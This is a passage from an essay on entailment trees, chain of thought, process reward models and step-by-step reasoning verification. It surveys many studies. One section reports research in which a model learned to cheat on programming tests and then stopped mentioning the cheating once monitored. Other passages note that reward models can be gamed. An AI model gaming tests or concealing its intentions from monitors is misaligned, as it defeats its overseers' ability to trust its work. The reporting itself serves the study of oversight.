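Dalvi and colleagues published EntailmentBank in 2021. Within a year or so, researchers had found that they could get step-by-step reasoning from a language model much more easily by asking for it in the prompt, a method called chain of thought. Zhong and colleagues, who built VeryTrace, call it the dominant approach to complex reasoning.

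### Why researchers moved on

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put eight worked examples into a prompt, each with its reasoning written out, and the model imitated them. This raised their largest model's score on school mathematics problems from 18% to 57%. The method also helped with common-sense questions and letter puzzles, and it helped large models far more than small ones. A few months later, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" often worked without any examples. By contrast, EntailmentBank had taken 600 paid hours to annotate and covered only school science.

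Developers then began to train models by reinforcement learning, rewarding each final answer that matched the answer key. The reward doesn't depend on the steps, so training also reinforces a bad step that happens to precede right answers. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* that such rewards often miss flawed steps.

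In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards for right answers and correct formatting. The model's score on a competition mathematics exam rose from 16% to 71%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek had also tried scoring individual steps, but found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or judge whether one was correct, and the model could learn to exploit the scorer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off: rewards for answers don't show which step failed, but rewards for steps are harder to collect and easier to game.

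Ignoring the steps may still lower accuracy somewhat. In *PRIME* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 37.1% on mathematics and engineering problems after training on answers alone, and 41.7% when the reward also required sound reasoning.

### Chain of thought against tree search

*LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) compared the two approaches on 1,790 logic problems from five datasets, including ProofWriter. Its system takes a fact, asks a model which rules the fact satisfies at least in part, and applies one rule at a time. If a rule needs a second fact, the system looks for it among the supplied facts and those derived so far. As in SCSearch, the model doesn't see the hypothesis while it draws conclusions.

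He and Roy checked the proofs by hand and counted a proof as correct only if every step leading to the answer was valid. All the methods below used GPT-4o except the last, which is a reasoning model used on its own.

| Method | Correct proofs | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | 72.0% | 4.4 steps in one reply |
| Selection-inference | 70.4% | 17.0 model calls |
| LAMBADA | 81.6% | 21.5 model calls |
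| Tree of Thoughts, an earlier search method | 83.1% | 15.7 model calls |
| LogicTree | 95.6% | 20.3 model calls |
| o3-mini | 88.0% | hidden |

Searching for a proof still helped, but it took about 20 model calls instead of one. Selection-inference, which had easily beaten chain of thought with a small model in 2022, now did slightly worse than chain of thought because it kept repeating inferences or choosing facts that didn't advance the proof. o3-mini, without a search program, beat every method except LogicTree. Newer reasoning models would probably narrow the gap with LogicTree.

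These puzzles also suit trees because they come with all the facts and rules needed. Chain of thought works on almost any question because the model can draw on what it already knows. In *An Entailment Tree Generation Approach for Multimodal Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found existing tree generators too inaccurate for questions about images, tables and text, so they had GPT-3.5 draft the trees instead. They also found that only about 1% of the questions in one of their two datasets needed three or more steps, so a tree would often have added little.

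Trees should be easier to check, because each conclusion comes with its premises and failed attempts are left out. Some evidence suggests that layout matters. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 people checked model-written solutions in several formats, and those who saw a graph were the most accurate. But these were mathematics problems, where a reader can redo the calculation.

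### Scoring steps outside mathematics

The idea of judging one step at a time survived in *process reward models*, which score each step of a free-form solution. Most early ones were trained on mathematics. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they work in other subjects. A model answers each question many times, and the reward model gives more weight to answers whose reasoning it scores higher. One leading mathematics reward model improved on a simple majority vote by 4.8 points in mathematics, but by only 0.2 in history and 0.3 in philosophy.

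Zeng and colleagues then trained a scorer on 14 subjects. In law, it improved on a majority vote by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the mathematics scorer. A larger language model had labelled the training steps, and from a small sample checked by hand, the researchers estimated that about 75% of the solutions had correct labels. They had given the labelling model the right answer and definitions of good and bad steps. When they removed both, agreement on the solutions first labelled correct fell from 83% to 7%. The labels may therefore depend heavily on each solution's final answer.

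Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, used the same training data to compare scoring each step with scoring the whole solution. Outside mathematics, scorers that gave one verdict on the whole solution did as well as step scorers or better. The best scorer overall wrote out an assessment before giving its verdict.

They give two main reasons. First, step labels are noisy, and a longer solution gives a step scorer more chances to reject something good. Under certain assumptions, they prove that a step scorer's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while a whole-solution scorer's error stays within a fixed limit. Second, reasoning models make mistakes and then correct them. In the mathematics data they examined, 15.3% of solutions contained a wrong step but reached the right answer. Step scorers did especially badly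 on these because their training treats everything after the first error as wrong.

That last problem should matter less for trees, which leave out abandoned attempts. Lee and colleagues also measured success by whether the scorer could identify correct answers. A scorer that does this well can still give a high score to a bad argument for a true conclusion, and a reader of an entailment tree needs to know when the argument is bad.

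Medicine has the most detailed test of whether a scorer can find the bad steps. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) took correct reasoning about 13,370 medical questions and had language models insert 14 kinds of error. Eighty-six physicians helped review the errors. In one example, the altered reasoning includes a made-up blood-test result, relies on it in two later steps, and still reaches the right diagnosis, so it would get full marks if only the final answer were scored.

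Zheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about half of this material. On the rest it scored 86.6 out of 100, compared with 75.4 for GPT-5.4, the best of 20 models that they only prompted. The comparison favours the trained model, since it had practised on errors planted in the same way. Its results varied greatly by type of error:

| Planted error | Share of bad steps caught |
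| --- | --- |
| A wrong number | 97.5% |
| Dismissing an alternative treatment or explanation | 96.8% |
| A skipped safety check | 68.8% |
| A missing prerequisite | 53.4% |

The weakest result is for missing premises, the most common fault in human-written arguments. A scorer that reads each step in turn can easily miss an omission. An entailment tree lists what each step depends on, so the gap should be easier to spot, though Zheng and colleagues didn't test that.

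The problem of several valid proofs also arises in medicine. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) points out that more than one path can be consistent with the guidelines for a patient's case, so comparing a model with a single reference path penalises good reasoning. Its method averages the reward over several plausible paths and gives credit for the path only if the final answer is right.

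### Building the tree afterwards

A model can also reason freely first and add the structure afterward. The simplest version splits an answer into claims and checks each one. A system by Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025) also identifies which claims depend on which, then deletes doubtful claims so that each remaining claim still has the claims that support it. On mathematics problems, it could make 90% of its edited answers fully correct while keeping at least 80% of the original claims.

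Other tools recover the whole graph. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), GPT-5 reads finished reasoning and lists the earlier steps that each step relies on. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) uses such links to distinguish steps that are wrong in themselves from valid steps that rely on a false premise. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) compares the graphs of several attempts at one question and reworks the steps where they disagree.

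All of this depends on getting the links between steps right. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested whether models can do this on 2,417 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Given a question and the paragraphs, the models had to write out the smaller questions, their answers, and which depended on which. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 96% of the steps in the reference graphs and 89% of the links, while Llama-3.1-8B recovered 69% of the steps and 34% of the links. On questions with four steps, Claude's recovery of links fell to 81%. Some of the differences counted as errors may be valid alternatives, as with EntailmentBank.

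Liu and colleagues then asked what a correct graph is good for. Adding it to the prompt didn't help: Llama-3.1-70B answered 56.2% of questions correctly with the graph and 57.2% with ordinary chain of thought. The graph was more useful for calculating confidence. Suppose the question is where a film's director was born. If the model names director A in eight samples out of ten and B in two, and then answers "Paris" 90% of the time for A and 50% for B, its confidence in Paris is

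$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82.$$

Confidence calculated this way ranked a right answer above a wrong one 79.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for counting how often chain of thought gave the same answer. The improvement did not appear with another model, Qwen3-32B. When the final answer was wrong, the intermediate step with the lowest confidence was the first faulty one 70% of the time, which would save a reader a lot of work in finding the error, provided the graph is right.

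### Reading the reasoning for signs of trouble

Developers also watch reasoning text for signs that a model is about to misbehave. This differs from checking an argument because they are looking for a stated intention and don't need to judge whether each step follows.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). A model in training had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making the tests end early, and it often wrote its plan in plain words in its reasoning. GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it had only the actions. A monitor like this might catch a model reasoning that the user owns a construction company and would like a runway, even though neither fact would appear in the finished airport tree.

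When Baker and colleagues made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, the model kept cheating but eventually stopped writing about it. Training a model to produce steps that a checker approves carries a similar risk. Monitoring also relies on the model needing to write down its plans, and faithfulness tests suggest that models don't always write them down.

### How much tree research is left?

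Judging by recent publications, there has been very little work on entailment trees since chain-of-thought. Two papers from 2025 and 2026, one by Shi and colleagues and one by Gupta, report new results on EntailmentBank. Two preprint searches for further work, each returning seven papers, found no others. The closest match was Li and colleagues' study of reasoning in scientific papers. By contrast, a single search for step rewards in medicine returned five papers from 2026: *MedPRMBench*, *Latent Decision Flow Rewards*, *FaithMed*, *Breaking Failure Cascades* and *MAPLE*.

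That suggests roughly one or two EntailmentBank papers a year. The searches could miss papers that appeared only in conference proceedings, or that build the same kind of argument but call it a reasoning graph.

### Could trees come back?

Explicit proofs have regained importance in mathematics because programs can check them. In 2026, the proof checker Lean checked several major AI results. No such checker exists for ordinary claims like P3 in the airport tree.

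The case for returning to entailment trees is mostly that they now take less work. Early models had to learn from more than a thousand hand-written trees before they could write even short ones. A strong current model can draft a tree from a prompt. It could reason in any format, then lay out the argument as a tree for the few conclusions that somebody needs to check. Another model could check the steps, leaving people to review the disputed premises.

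The argument against entailment trees is that the same improvements make them redundant. Strong models can answer many questions without a tree, and Lee and colleagues found that judging a whole solution at once worked at least as well as judging each step. If a judge can assess the original reasoning reliably, rewriting it as a tree adds work and another chance for error. A tidy tree could even hide a gap that was obvious in the original.

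The second argument is convincing when the aim is to get more answers right. It is weaker when someone has to decide whether to accept an answer that no judge can reliably grade. An airport planner who hears that a model is 90% confident in a runway has no specific claim to question, whereas one who sees P3 can ask where the evidence comes from. Trees that are easy to generate would help that planner, but they would also make it easy to produce a hundred arguments for the runway and show only the most persuasive.
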